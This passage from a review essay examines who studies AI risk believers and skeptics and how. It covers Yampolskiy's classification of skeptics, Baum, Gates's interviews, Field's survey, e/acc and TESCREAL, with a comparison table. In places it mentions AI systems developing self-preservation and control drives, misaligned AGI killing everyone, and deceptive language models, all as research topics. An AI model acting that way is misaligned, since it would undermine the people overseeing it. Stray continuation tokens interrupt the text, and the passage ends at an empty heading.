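*Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (2023), an article in the International Journal of Communication, is broader still. It treats new media as gateways to possible futures and goes back to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when people increasingly imagined they were entering a "wireless century". If each new medium produces similar hopes, some causes of optimism about AI are probably older than AI, and the same could be true of fears about it.

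*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) comes closer to the subject of risk. It is a close reading of two essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. "Imaginary" is the science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared vision of a future that a society hopes to reach through science and technology. The paper first examines how each writer builds the argument, handles risk and uncertainty, and tells a story. It then compares the essays to find features they share despite their differences in style and length. It attributes the most stable of these features to the writers' structural position, roughly their place in the industry, rather than to their individual choices.

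This is a social explanation, much like the one Ahmed and colleagues gave for the AI safety community, but comparing the essays can't establish that it is correct. Two people in similar positions may write similar essays because of those positions, because they have read the same books, or because they are describing the same technology. An essay on the same subject by someone in a quite different position would help to separate these possibilities. *The Compulsory Imaginary* makes no claim about whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret the essays.

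*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) applies the same method, critical discourse analysis, to the "AI executive elite". Its title is already a judgement, and its bibliography includes well-known critics of faith in technology, such as Evgeny Morozov on the "folly" of technological solutionism and Kentaro Toyama on the "cult of technology". It also cites several works that question critical discourse analysis. A common complaint about the method is that analysts find in a text the politics they brought to it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why executives are optimistic, because an analyst who assumes that optimism serves power will easily find passages that fit.

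Scholars can criticise industry optimists without being AI risk believers. Many critics of Silicon Valley object to its power and wealth, and some, like Paris Marx, also doubt warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

### Several movements called accelerationism

Research on accelerationists covers several movements with the same name. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) says he coined the term more than ten years ago. He defines accelerationism as a cultural movement whose members embrace technology and abstract thinking to break through to a future after capitalism. Noys is a critic of the movement and thinks few of its members are left. *Speed, demon! Accelerationism's rhetoric of weird, mystical, cosmic love* (Zager, 2024), a peer-reviewed article, examines one of its stranger branches, whose writers use occult and mystical language to evoke a nihilistic future without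 capitalism or human beings. Scholars of terrorism use the word for the far-right belief that mass violence is the best way to bring about a new order.

E/acc is newer than all of these and has different aims. Its followers want to speed up profitable innovation, and they do not oppose capitalism. Counting every article with "accelerationism" in its title would greatly overstate how much scholars have written about AI risk skeptics.

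The movements do share some ancestors. *Merchants of Death*, a critical magazine article by Breland, traces e/acc to the far-right philosopher Nick Land, but notes that its present advocates keep their distance from him. Land described "hyperstition" as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component", a definition quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). An idea about the future spreads, people act on it, and their actions help make it come true. Land thought capitalism was especially sensitive to this, because confidence stimulates an economy and a loss of confidence depresses it. Anyone who accepted this would have a reason to spread optimism about AI, and to resent people who spread fear, whatever the evidence about the technology. This reasoning could lead people to e/acc, but Land's readers may be a small minority of the movement.

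*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* is mainly about what people discuss with chatbots. It mentions e/acc in a footnote, as a counterpoint to effective altruism. It also quotes Turner, who said in 2017, some five years before e/acc existed, that accelerationism fits the way companies market electronic devices, with the promise of leaving the messy physical world behind.

Research on e/acc is harder to find than commentary on it. The bibliography of *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* includes one work with "effective accelerationism" in its title. Its stated subject is the movement's ethical, technological and social implications, rather than the people who hold the view and how they came to hold it.

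Journalists and essayists have written more about the people. Asparouhova (2024), in *Tech Strikes Back*, attributes accelerationism's growth partly to a belief among technology workers that America no longer values progress and innovation. Her essay is sympathetic, and The New Atlantis introduced it by calling accelerationism "an overdue corrective to years of doom and gloom". She similarly said on the radio in January 2025 that e/acc began as a response to pessimism and became a source of pride in what the industry makes (Marketplace, *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*, 2025). Breland, by contrast, considers the movement intellectually hollow.

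Asparouhova and Breland disagree about whether e/acc is good, but both attribute its popularity to causes other than evidence about AI. Asparouhova cites mood and pride, and Breland cites intellectual ancestry. These may be real causes, but they don't explain how a follower of e/acc answers the argument that an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in October 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he thinks society has believed lies about new technologies, of which AI is only the latest, and that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in the form of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator. He thus attributes other people's fear to old stories. His manifesto is useful material for a study of optimists, but it is advocacy rather than research.

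### Ethnographies of computer science laboratories

Dismissive researchers should be easier to study, since anthropologists and sociologists have observed computer scientists at work for decades. Diana Forsythe, whose work is a model for Ahmed's research, studied the builders of expert systems, which are programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. She found that the builders treated knowledge as a set of explicit rules and overlooked much of the practical and social know-how that specialists depend on. Steve Hoffman studied how university AI laboratories plan their research while depending on outside funders. Florian Jaton joined an image-processing laboratory and described how its members built an algorithm, including how they decided what would count as a correct answer.

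These ethnographers studied how people make software rather than catastrophic risk, but their work may still help explain skepticism. Someone who has spent months trying to make a program recognise objects in photographs has seen it fail in many silly ways, and may find talk of superintelligence absurd for that reason. Kaplan's project might similarly explain worry by the daily experience of training models that nobody fully understands. The explanation for skepticism will remain a guess until an ethnographer asks researchers about it.

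### Who studies skepticism, and how Yampolskiy classified it

The best-known studies of AI risk skepticism come from people who reject it or from projects funded by the AI safety community. The Forecasting Research Institute's joint study of both camps is an exception. The general pattern is not surprising, because researchers often investigate what stands in their way. But researchers who are sure that an opinion is wrong may look mainly for causes of error.

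Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the clearest case of an AI risk believer studying skeptics. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy set out to classify skeptics, find the root causes of their skepticism and suggest ways to reduce it. He borrowed terms from the debate over climate change, and defined "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He used the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligent systems, and conceded that the evidence for danger from them is weaker because they do not yet exist and nobody can test them.

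He described these types of skeptic:

- people with no training in AI safety, such as psychologists and web developers, who comment anyway;
- AI researchers whose expertise lies in some other branch of the field;
- members of skeptics' organisations, who are professionally inclined to doubt;
- people who do not know the literature on AI risk;
- people who have misunderstood that literature or met only its weaker arguments;
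- people whose careers or income depend on AI, or whose judgement suffers from a bias such as excessive optimism.

The list doesn't include people who understood the best arguments and were still unconvinced. Yampolskiy thinks such people are rare, because he believes it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best of the literature and remain unconvinced. He therefore attributes skepticism mostly to ignorance and self-interest. He also calls skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings". Some of his opponents are less polite, and he collects their insults in a long paragraph, from "luddite" to "AI weenies".

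Yet Yampolskiy, a committed believer in AI risk, devotes most of the paper to skeptics' reasons. He lists more than thirty objections and replies to most of them. One comes from LeCun, who argued that the drive to control resources and influence others is a product of human evolution, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. LeCun wrote that engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely stupid to make a coffee-fetching robot that destroyed everything in its path. Yampolskiy replies that such drives emerge for economic and game-theoretic reasons whether or not anyone programs them in.

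Yampolskiy also applies different standards to the two sides in his replies. He discounts the doubts of many AI researchers because knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its safety. But when skeptics complain that many leading safety researchers do not write code, he classes the complaint as a "biased" objection and says nobody needs to write code to understand the danger. He cites open letters signed by thousands of practitioners as proof of a consensus. When skeptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he disputes the claim, but he also says that facts "are not determined by democratic process". Each answer is defensible alone, but together they give weight to credentials and majorities when these favour belief in AI risk.

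Yampolskiy recommends education as the remedy for skepticism about AI risk, and notes that skeptics have recommended education too. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that machines would soon start designing ever more intelligent machines, and suggested teaching the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

Two years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, sorted skeptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". It classes some as "illusions", such as the idea that there is plenty of time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish skeptics, whom they describe as engaged in critical inquiry, from deniers, but then set out to refute the arguments of both. They blame the lack of urgency about AI on a lack of education.

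Some of the people Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer gave careful reasons. The computer scientist Michael Littman said that designing safety mechanisms for AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, because safety depends on context. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI safety researchers, Yampolskiy included, have published a great deal, but that doesn't show that the results will apply to machines nobody has built. Their better reply is that AI already operates in the world, so there is some context to work with. They also quote the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought things had a 90% chance of going well by default. That leaves a 10% chance of things going badly, so Shah may be closer to a believer than to a skeptic.

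They treat motives inconsistently. In the introduction, they promise to reveal critics' motivations implicitly, but they later write that nobody can in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has a hidden agenda. In a footnote, they deny that AI safety could be a scheme to collect money. They reason that if safety turned out to be easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs, humanity would still be better off for having considered the problem. That is a reason to fund the research, but it does not show that salaries have no effect on safety researchers' judgement. Yampolskiy had himself said in 2021 that salaries affect the judgement of people in the industry.

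### Skepticism as self-interest

Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered motives more cautiously. In 2018 he published a pair of papers in the journal *Information*. One of them, "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding, from politicised skepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. Baum's main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation.

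Baum found no comparable campaign about superintelligence. He thought much of the existing skepticism was honest, and he took no side on which beliefs were correct. But he did see three hints of politics. The psychologist Steven Pinker seemed to fit his doubts about superintelligence into a larger story of human progress, company leaders such as Zuckerberg had a reason to discourage the idea that computers are risky, and academics had a reputation to protect.

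The academics' motive comes from the history of their field. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that soon failed, and in Britain a critical 1973 report led to severe funding cuts. Researchers who lived through such "AI winters" learned that they could lose their grants over extravagant claims. On this account, a senior researcher who calls superintelligence science fiction may be protecting the field from another round of disappointment. This may be the most plausible social explanation of dismissive researchers, and it could be tested by checking whether older researchers are more dismissive than younger ones who know only the boom. Baum thought that the success of current AI had weakened the motive.

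He suggested that self-interest might also explain expressions of concern, since companies might say they worry about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their love of nature. Eight years later, Jordan accused the laboratories of something similar when he called their talk of regulation "theater". To find out whether self-interest explains reassurance or alarm, a researcher would need to compare people who know the same things but have different amounts at stake.

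Baum's evidence was suggestive at best. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, only two of which dismissed its risks, and another of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who were mostly liberal but disliked government regulation. The first finding does not fit the tobacco comparison well. Baum pointed out that a company's publicity may differ from its scientists' opinions, as ExxonMobil's did on climate change.

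In a companion paper on solutions, Baum notes that psychologists have found misinformation very hard to correct once people believe it, so he emphasises preventing misinformation about superintelligence from spreading. Yampolskiy adopted several of the paper's proposals as ways to reduce skepticism, including educating prominent people and damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation. Applying these proposals to skepticism is risky because nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, and a believer who sets out to punish misinformation may end up punishing disagreement.

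### Skepticism as unfamiliarity

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the main arguments for AI risk and recorded the researchers' responses. One example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, exploit nobody, and avoid side effects. The argument was that such wishes are hard to express mathematically, so a highly intelligent system might pursue something slightly different from what its designers wanted, with dangerous results.

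At some point in their interviews, 55 of the researchers accepted this argument, while 40 gave other answers without ever accepting it. Some doubters said that engineers would test systems and fix faults before release, or would choose goals that avoided the problem. Others said that humans have conflicting goals too, that AI doesn't need to match human wishes perfectly, or that ordinary research would deal with the problem. About 22% of all the interviewees thought people would never build AGI, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it.

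Ignorance of the literature can't be the main thing that separated doubters from the rest in this group. About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument, and about thirty people accepted it without having heard of alignment.

Gates's project was partly an attempt at persuasion. A fund for building up the field of AI safety supported the analysis, which ends with advice on how to approach researchers who might join the field. When Gates contacted the interviewees again after five or six months, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed frustrated or thought AGI impossible, so the firmest skeptics sometimes had less chance to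 explain their views.

Field based his 2025 survey partly on 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews. He used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the main objections, turned the nine most important into statements that people could accept or reject, and sorted these by categories from Yampolskiy's classification. Field and Yampolskiy both list University of Louisville addresses, so the people who study skepticism are quite a small group.

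Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. The safety researchers in the sample were mostly fellows of the Cambridge programme that funded the work. Among all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. The sample therefore included many skeptics, although Field warns that the most skeptical experts may have been less likely to reply.

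Field concludes that skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. In the abstract, Field reports his best-known figure, that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little, so the share who had heard of it must be well above 21%.

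The link between knowledge and worry, which Field calls strong, is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. He reports a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. A few comparisons look more striking. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, against 41% of those less familiar with it. But people who know such terms may have been worried before they learned them.

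People can be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the phrase means. People can also understand an argument and reject it. One respondent complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph. Another wrote that language models are "non-agential" and have no motives or objectives of their own.

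Field's survey also tested more directly whether skeptics doubt mainly because they have not encountered the arguments. If so, reading one should make them more concerned. Each participant read one short text, chosen at random: a summary of fears about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about several technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were too small to establish that the texts had any effect. The test was weak, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people stayed for the final part of the survey, but its results do not support the idea that skeptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments. Field suggests that people hold coherent worldviews and may be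 defensive about them.

The most concerned participants also had a gap in their knowledge. They knew slightly less than the rest about the practical methods of machine learning. Field explains this by saying that they are concerned with future superintelligent systems, and does not treat this gap as a possible cause of their worry. A skeptic could reverse the argument and say that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Jordan made a similar argument when he said that many worried employees were not really engineers. Neither group's gap in knowledge shows which side is right.

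The figures also provide little evidence that self-interest explains why some respondents dismiss the risks. Industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate the risks (averaging 3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale), but fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry. They were also less likely than academics to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were defending their employers against regulation.

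### Interviews that explain both sides

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to treating believers and skeptics the same way. In August and September 2025, the interviewers asked 25 researchers the same list of questions. Eleven were current or former scientists at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits, a startup and large technology firms. The questions covered whether they expected an intelligence explosion (recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating and no longer needs people), which parts of the idea they doubted, and what they thought the risks were. The interviewers also asked the first participants to recommend people they disagreed with.

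The companies' researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics were more likely to expect serious obstacles and to doubt that progress would become explosive. They worried about limits on computing power and data, or thought that models could carry out experiments but not come up with original ideas. One doctoral student argued that nobody can recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a machine to produce one.

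Field and colleagues explain both sides of this divide by the same kinds of causes (culture, careers and money), which is close to what Bloor calls symmetry. The academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and another participant said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies work where managers encourage such discussions, commercial incentives are enormous, and committed believers are more likely to apply for jobs. Skeptical participants added that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

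The study also includes evidence from both sides, though less evenly. Participants at the companies said they had seen rapid progress first-hand and watched earlier objections fail. The results include the academics' technical doubts, but the discussion of why the two groups differ focuses more on academic culture. One company researcher thought it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in" than many politicians. Someone who read only the discussion might conclude that academics' views, unlike those of company researchers, rest on habit rather than evidence.

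In this small group, company researchers were the least doubtful about an intelligence explosion. This fits poorly with the view that commercial interest produces skepticism. If working for an AI company made people play down the danger, company researchers should have been the most doubtful. Commercial interest could still have influenced them, because a belief that AI will soon improve itself helps attract investors. But that is a reason to overstate AI's power, not to play down its danger as Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco companies would suggest.

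The study provides less evidence about thorough skeptics. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself. This is partly because many of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues contacted had published on self-improvement or taken part in related workshops, and someone who thinks the subject silly would probably not have done either. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains people for AI safety research, funded the study. One person did most of the analysis, and Claude helped sort participants' positions into categories.

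The interviewers often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind. A researcher at a large technology company said that he or she might take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on. Stating a reason for skepticism this way lets a later interviewer check whether models have improved as described and whether the skeptic's opinion has changed as a result.

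## How the two literatures compare in size and tone

Few researchers have asked both sides the same questions, as Field and colleagues did in their interviews, so a comparison has to draw on separate works. The table lists the main ones found in searches and tallied by hand. It is not a systematic review, so a more thorough search could change the totals. It omits journalism, manifestos, unfinished fieldwork and the older kinds of accelerationism.

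| Study | Group studied | Method | Asks why they hold their view of AI risk? | Explanation offered | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geraci (2010) | Hopeful transhumanist writers | Reading of texts | No | Patterns inherited from religious apocalypse | Descriptive |
| Gleiberman | Effective altruists | Reading of texts | No | Public causes lead newcomers to core ones | Suspicious |
| Singler (2019) | People who hope for or fear superintelligence | Study of religion | In part | Religious patterns of hope and despair | Descriptive |
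| Ahmed and colleagues (2024) | AI safety community | Grants, forums and other documents | In part | Community-building and research reinforce each other | Restrained but critical |
| Taillandier and colleagues (2025) | Effective altruists choosing causes, including AI safety | Interviews and documents | In part | Arguments, intuition and shared methods | Even |
| *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026) | AI safety researchers | Experiments, co-authorship, job advertisements | No | Universities, firms and non-profits trade skills and money | Even |
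| *From Paperclips to Bombs* | LessWrong users | Forum discussions | No | None | Descriptive |
| McLean (2024) | AI safety experts | Interviews | No | None | Sympathetic |
| Baum (2018) | Skeptics | Comparison with the tobacco industry | Yes | Honest doubt, politics, self-interest | Cautious |
| Yampolskiy (2021) | Skeptics | Classification of objections | Yes | Ignorance, self-interest, bias | Opposed |
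| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) | Skeptics | Classification of objections | Yes | Mistaken thinking, lack of education | Opposed |
| Gates (2022) | Both sides: machine learning researchers | Interviews | Yes | The researchers' own arguments | Friendly, but hopes to persuade |
| Field (2025) | Both sides: AI experts | Survey | Yes | Unfamiliarity, worldview | Leans towards concern |
| Field and colleagues (2026) | Both sides: AI researchers | Interviews | Yes, about an intelligence explosion | Culture, careers, money, experience | Mostly even |
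| Barbrook and Cameron (1995) | Silicon Valley | Essay | No | Counterculture and free markets | Critical |
| Turner (2006) | Stewart Brand's circle | History | No | Counterculture gave computers a new image | Even |
| Nachtwey and Seidl | Technology entrepreneurs | Analysis of texts | No | Belief in profitable technical solutions | Critical |
| *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) | Writers of two essays on AGI | Close reading | In part | The writers' position in the industry | Critical |
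| *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) | AI executives | Discourse analysis | In part | Excessive trust in technology, political events | Critical, with exceptions |
| Forsythe | Builders of expert systems | Ethnography | No | A narrow idea of knowledge | Critical |
| Hoffman | University AI laboratories | Ethnography | No | Dependence on outside funders | Even |
| Jaton | An image-processing laboratory | Ethnography | No | The daily work of building an algorithm | Even |

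Some of these entries are debatable. Navaie, for example, calls Ahmed and colleagues' study an ethnography, although it began with a list of grants. The stance labels are rough judgements, and another reader might change several.

### Counting only studies of views on AI risk

A narrow count includes only studies of people's views on catastrophic AI risk or of communities that formed around those views. It excludes Geraci, who studied mostly hopeful writers, and Gleiberman, who studied effective altruism in general. That leaves six works on believers, three on skeptics and three on both. Adding the Forecasting Research Institute's joint study of the two camps would make four on both.

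The difference is greater if only outside scholars count. Singler, Ahmed's team and Taillandier's team all studied believers or their institutions from outside, and so did *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a study by sociologists. Yampolskiy, a committed believer, wrote or co-wrote two of the three works on skeptics. Baum, who directs an institute devoted to global catastrophes, wrote the third. No sociologist or anthropologist in the table studied AI risk skeptics as such.

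The best argument for the narrow rule is that it fits the question of why people like Jensen Huang are calm about AI. To answer that, researchers need to ask them about the danger. Histories of Silicon Valley's faith in technology can't explain their calm, because worried executives such as Amodei share that faith.

The result reverses if the rule is changed slightly to count only studies in which researchers directly ask why people hold their view. All three works on skeptics then qualify, while none of the six on believers qualifies fully and three qualify in part. So social scientists have paid more attention to believers, but skeptics have more often had to explain their opinion, usually to people who disagreed with it.

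The narrow rule must also separate research about believers from research that consults them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) drew on interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk and none who doubt it. Its stated reasons were a lack of resources for a representative sample and the interviewees' familiarity with the evidence. The review assesses whether AI is dangerous, so it belongs to neither literature, but a careless count of interviews with worried researchers would include it.

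### Counting research on Silicon Valley and AI laboratories

A broad rule counts all research on Silicon Valley's ideology and on AI laboratories as work on skeptics. The table has eight such works. If they move to the skeptics' column, and Geraci and Gleiberman return to the believers', there are eleven works on skeptics and eight on believers. A fuller search would probably widen that lead, because scholars have been writing critically about Silicon Valley since at least the 1990s. The argument that the attention gap is only apparent is based on this broader count.

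The case for the broad rule is that people who fear a catastrophe found institutes, award fellowships and hold meetings, where anthropologists can observe them. People who aren't worried rarely organize around their lack of concern, so research on its causes may be filed under other subjects. Someone who wanted to know why most people eat meat would learn little from studies of "non-vegetarians" and a great deal from histories of farming, cooking and trade. Similarly, an executive may be unconcerned about AI because of a general confidence in technology that he acquired long before anyone asked him about extinction. If so, research on that confidence is research on skepticism, even if it never mentions AI risk.

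First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024) supports this case. It carried Ahmed and colleagues' paper, the best-known study of AI safety, but its criticism extends beyond believers to the people who own and run the industry. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that a few rich and powerful industrialists, and the ideology they hold, seem to limit what mainstream computer science outlets publish.

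The issue's history also suggests that published work may understate how much critical research exists. Burrell told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she knew of several papers about power in AI that had not found a venue, including one of her own that a conference had rejected. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative about the community or too general, which he took as a sign of pressure against criticism. Some of those reviewers may have been right, and the special issue's publication does not settle whether they were, because its contributors reviewed one another's work.

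Burrell and Metcalf complain about what computer scientists can publish. Their complaint does not explain why an industrialist thinks AI is safe, and some powerful industrialists do not think it is.

The main weakness of the broad rule is that it counts a large body of research as being about skeptics, although nobody recorded the subjects' views about catastrophe. The members of Jaton's laboratory may have had no opinion, and research on technology executives in general includes those who are worried. If the eight works count for neither side, there are eight works on believers and three on skeptics; if they count for both, there are sixteen and eleven, so believers lead by five either way. Skeptics lead only if studies of the technology industry count as studies of skeptics, which is in doubt.

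### Whether scholars are harsher on one side

The evidence is weaker for a stance gap than for an attention gap. None of the six narrow-rule studies of believers is hostile, although Ahmed and colleagues are wary of the community's influence. Other writing on believers is harsher. *Whose Safety?* calls AI safety "a field deeply connected to eugenics". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics attribute the interest in existential risk to elitism, since wealthy people are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone does. Those researchers also think the focus shows a lack of care for the minorities whom algorithms already harm.

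Writing about industry can be just as severe. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* defines its subject as an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology, so an executive who fits the description is at fault by definition. But the study's results are milder than its vocabulary. It covers 14 texts that members of the AI elite published between 2017 and 2025. It labels individual sentences as for or against the doctrine, then scores each text on how far it leans towards the doctrine and how evenly it balances the two sides. The executives differed widely. Their writing became more polarised, and on the whole more favourable to the doctrine, after the release of ChatGPT. The paper also has a category for self-critical enthusiasm, "Benign Techno-Optimism".

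One of the paper's findings shows how an analyst's stance can affect the explanation. The paper identifies a common tactic in which writers admit a risk only so they can propose more technology. That may be true of some executives, but a person who sincerely feared AI and thought technical research was the best remedy might write the same passage.

Most people who study skeptics disagree with them, but their studies can still be fair. Field, for example, warns that skepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and compares it with skepticism about climate science, but he also warns that undue alarm could do harm. He regrets that the debate has become tribal, with each side calling the other names.

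Social scientists and other academic critics have been hard on both worried communities and confident executives, sometimes for the same reasons. These works therefore do not show that scholars criticize only believers.

### TESCREAL, one ideology for both sides

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat much of the dispute over AI risk as a quarrel within one ideology, which they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early form of organised transhumanism, and cosmists look forward to humanity merging with technology and spreading through space. Torres set out the argument for a general audience in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* before First Monday published the academic version.

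On this account, the seven movements share a hope that AGI will create a utopia of abundance, long life and space colonies. Some of their members came to fear that AGI would kill everyone instead. Others, such as Andreessen, think this very unlikely and want to develop AGI faster. Torres places both camps, and the moderates between them, within the same worldview. Torres criticises the fearful for putting trillions of possible future people above those alive now, and the accelerationists for wanting little or no regulation. Torres told Hendrix about belonging to the movement for ten years and working on AI safety.

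This work is hard to classify as a study of believers or of skeptics. Counting it once on each side leaves the gap unchanged. There is some reason to count it only as a study of believers, since rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are closely tied to AI safety, and doing so widens the gap. Leaving it out would ignore one of the best-known academic criticisms of either side.

The decision is harder because the Truthdig article's definition of "TESCREAList" changes. Early on, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Later it means anyone "linked to" more than one of them, which is much wider, since a person can have links to a movement without accepting its ideas. The examples there include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI built under present conditions would kill everyone, and Altman, whose company is trying to build it. Dismissive researchers such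 as Michael Jordan, who regards the subject as science fiction, do not seem to fit either version, so the argument leaves out one of the three kinds of skeptic.

It also answers a different question. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the paper is meant to explain how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates the attempt to build it. Torres made the same point to Hendrix, saying that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. A shared ideology may well help explain why people on both sides take AGI seriously, but it can't by itself explain why some of them expect disaster and others don't, since they all share it.

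Critics have objected to the grouping itself. Ozy Brennan argued in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who are sympathetic to transhumanism, complained that some of the grouped ideas contradict one another. Torres partly addresses this by comparing the ideologies to suburbs that have grown together without clear borders, and many of the same people did help found several of them. But overlapping membership is weaker evidence of a single movement than shared belief would be. If Brennan is right, the TESCREAL paper is several studies under one name, and each would need its own row in the table.

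### Why counts of safety and ethics papers do not settle the matter

Large bibliometric studies (statistical studies of publications) cover AI safety and AI ethics, but they may not measure the attention gap well. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They used a language model to discard irrelevant results and kept 6,442 papers. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two fields.

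*Whose Safety?* drew its 2,182 safety papers, and another 4,226 on ethics, from 69,290 papers at ten conferences over the same years. It also found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

Both studies count research by these fields, but the attention gap concerns research about the people in them. If a worried engineer publishes a paper on how to detect deception in a language model, it adds one to the safety total but doesn't explain why the engineer is worried. Ahmed and colleagues' paper does study such people, but it appears in neither count because it was published in a journal, First Monday, and both studies cover only conferences.

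AI safety and AI ethics also correspond poorly to believers and skeptics. Many ethics researchers study biased software and have published no opinion on extinction. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among ethics researchers, that concern with unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on present harms. Someone who makes this argument may be a skeptic, or may accept the danger but think other problems are more urgent. The fields also overlap. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% used a mixture of safety and ethics terms.

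Even as measures of the fields, the totals depend heavily on definitions. Roytburg and Miller found almost as many purely safety papers (2,874) as purely ethics papers (2,959), while *Whose Safety?* reports nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The two studies don't cover exactly the same conferences, but *Whose Safety?* also attributes the difference to its narrower definition of safety, which leaves out general work on making AI systems robust or explainable. Definitions also affect the count of studies about believers and skeptics, where the numbers are far smaller and a few decisions can reverse the result.

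A third collection has nearly equal numbers of ethics papers (1,770) and safety papers (1,780) because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled it for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and other groups, and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, including those on LessWrong.

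Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to find problems that safety and ethics researchers could work on together. They chose not to study how to connect the two communities or their philosophies, because that would take anthropological or sociological research beyond the scope of their paper, though they called such research "extremely important".

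## The case that uneven attention produces uneven explanation

Studying one side more than the other may do harm by leaving readers with a poor understanding of why people on each side think as they do. Someone who has read ten accurate studies of believers and one accurate study of skeptics may come to attribute believers' fear to their circumstances and skeptics' calm to good judgement, although no researcher intended this. It can happen because the studies lack comparison groups, because researchers offer more explanations for one side's views, or because readers start to treat the less-studied view as normal.

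### The missing comparison group

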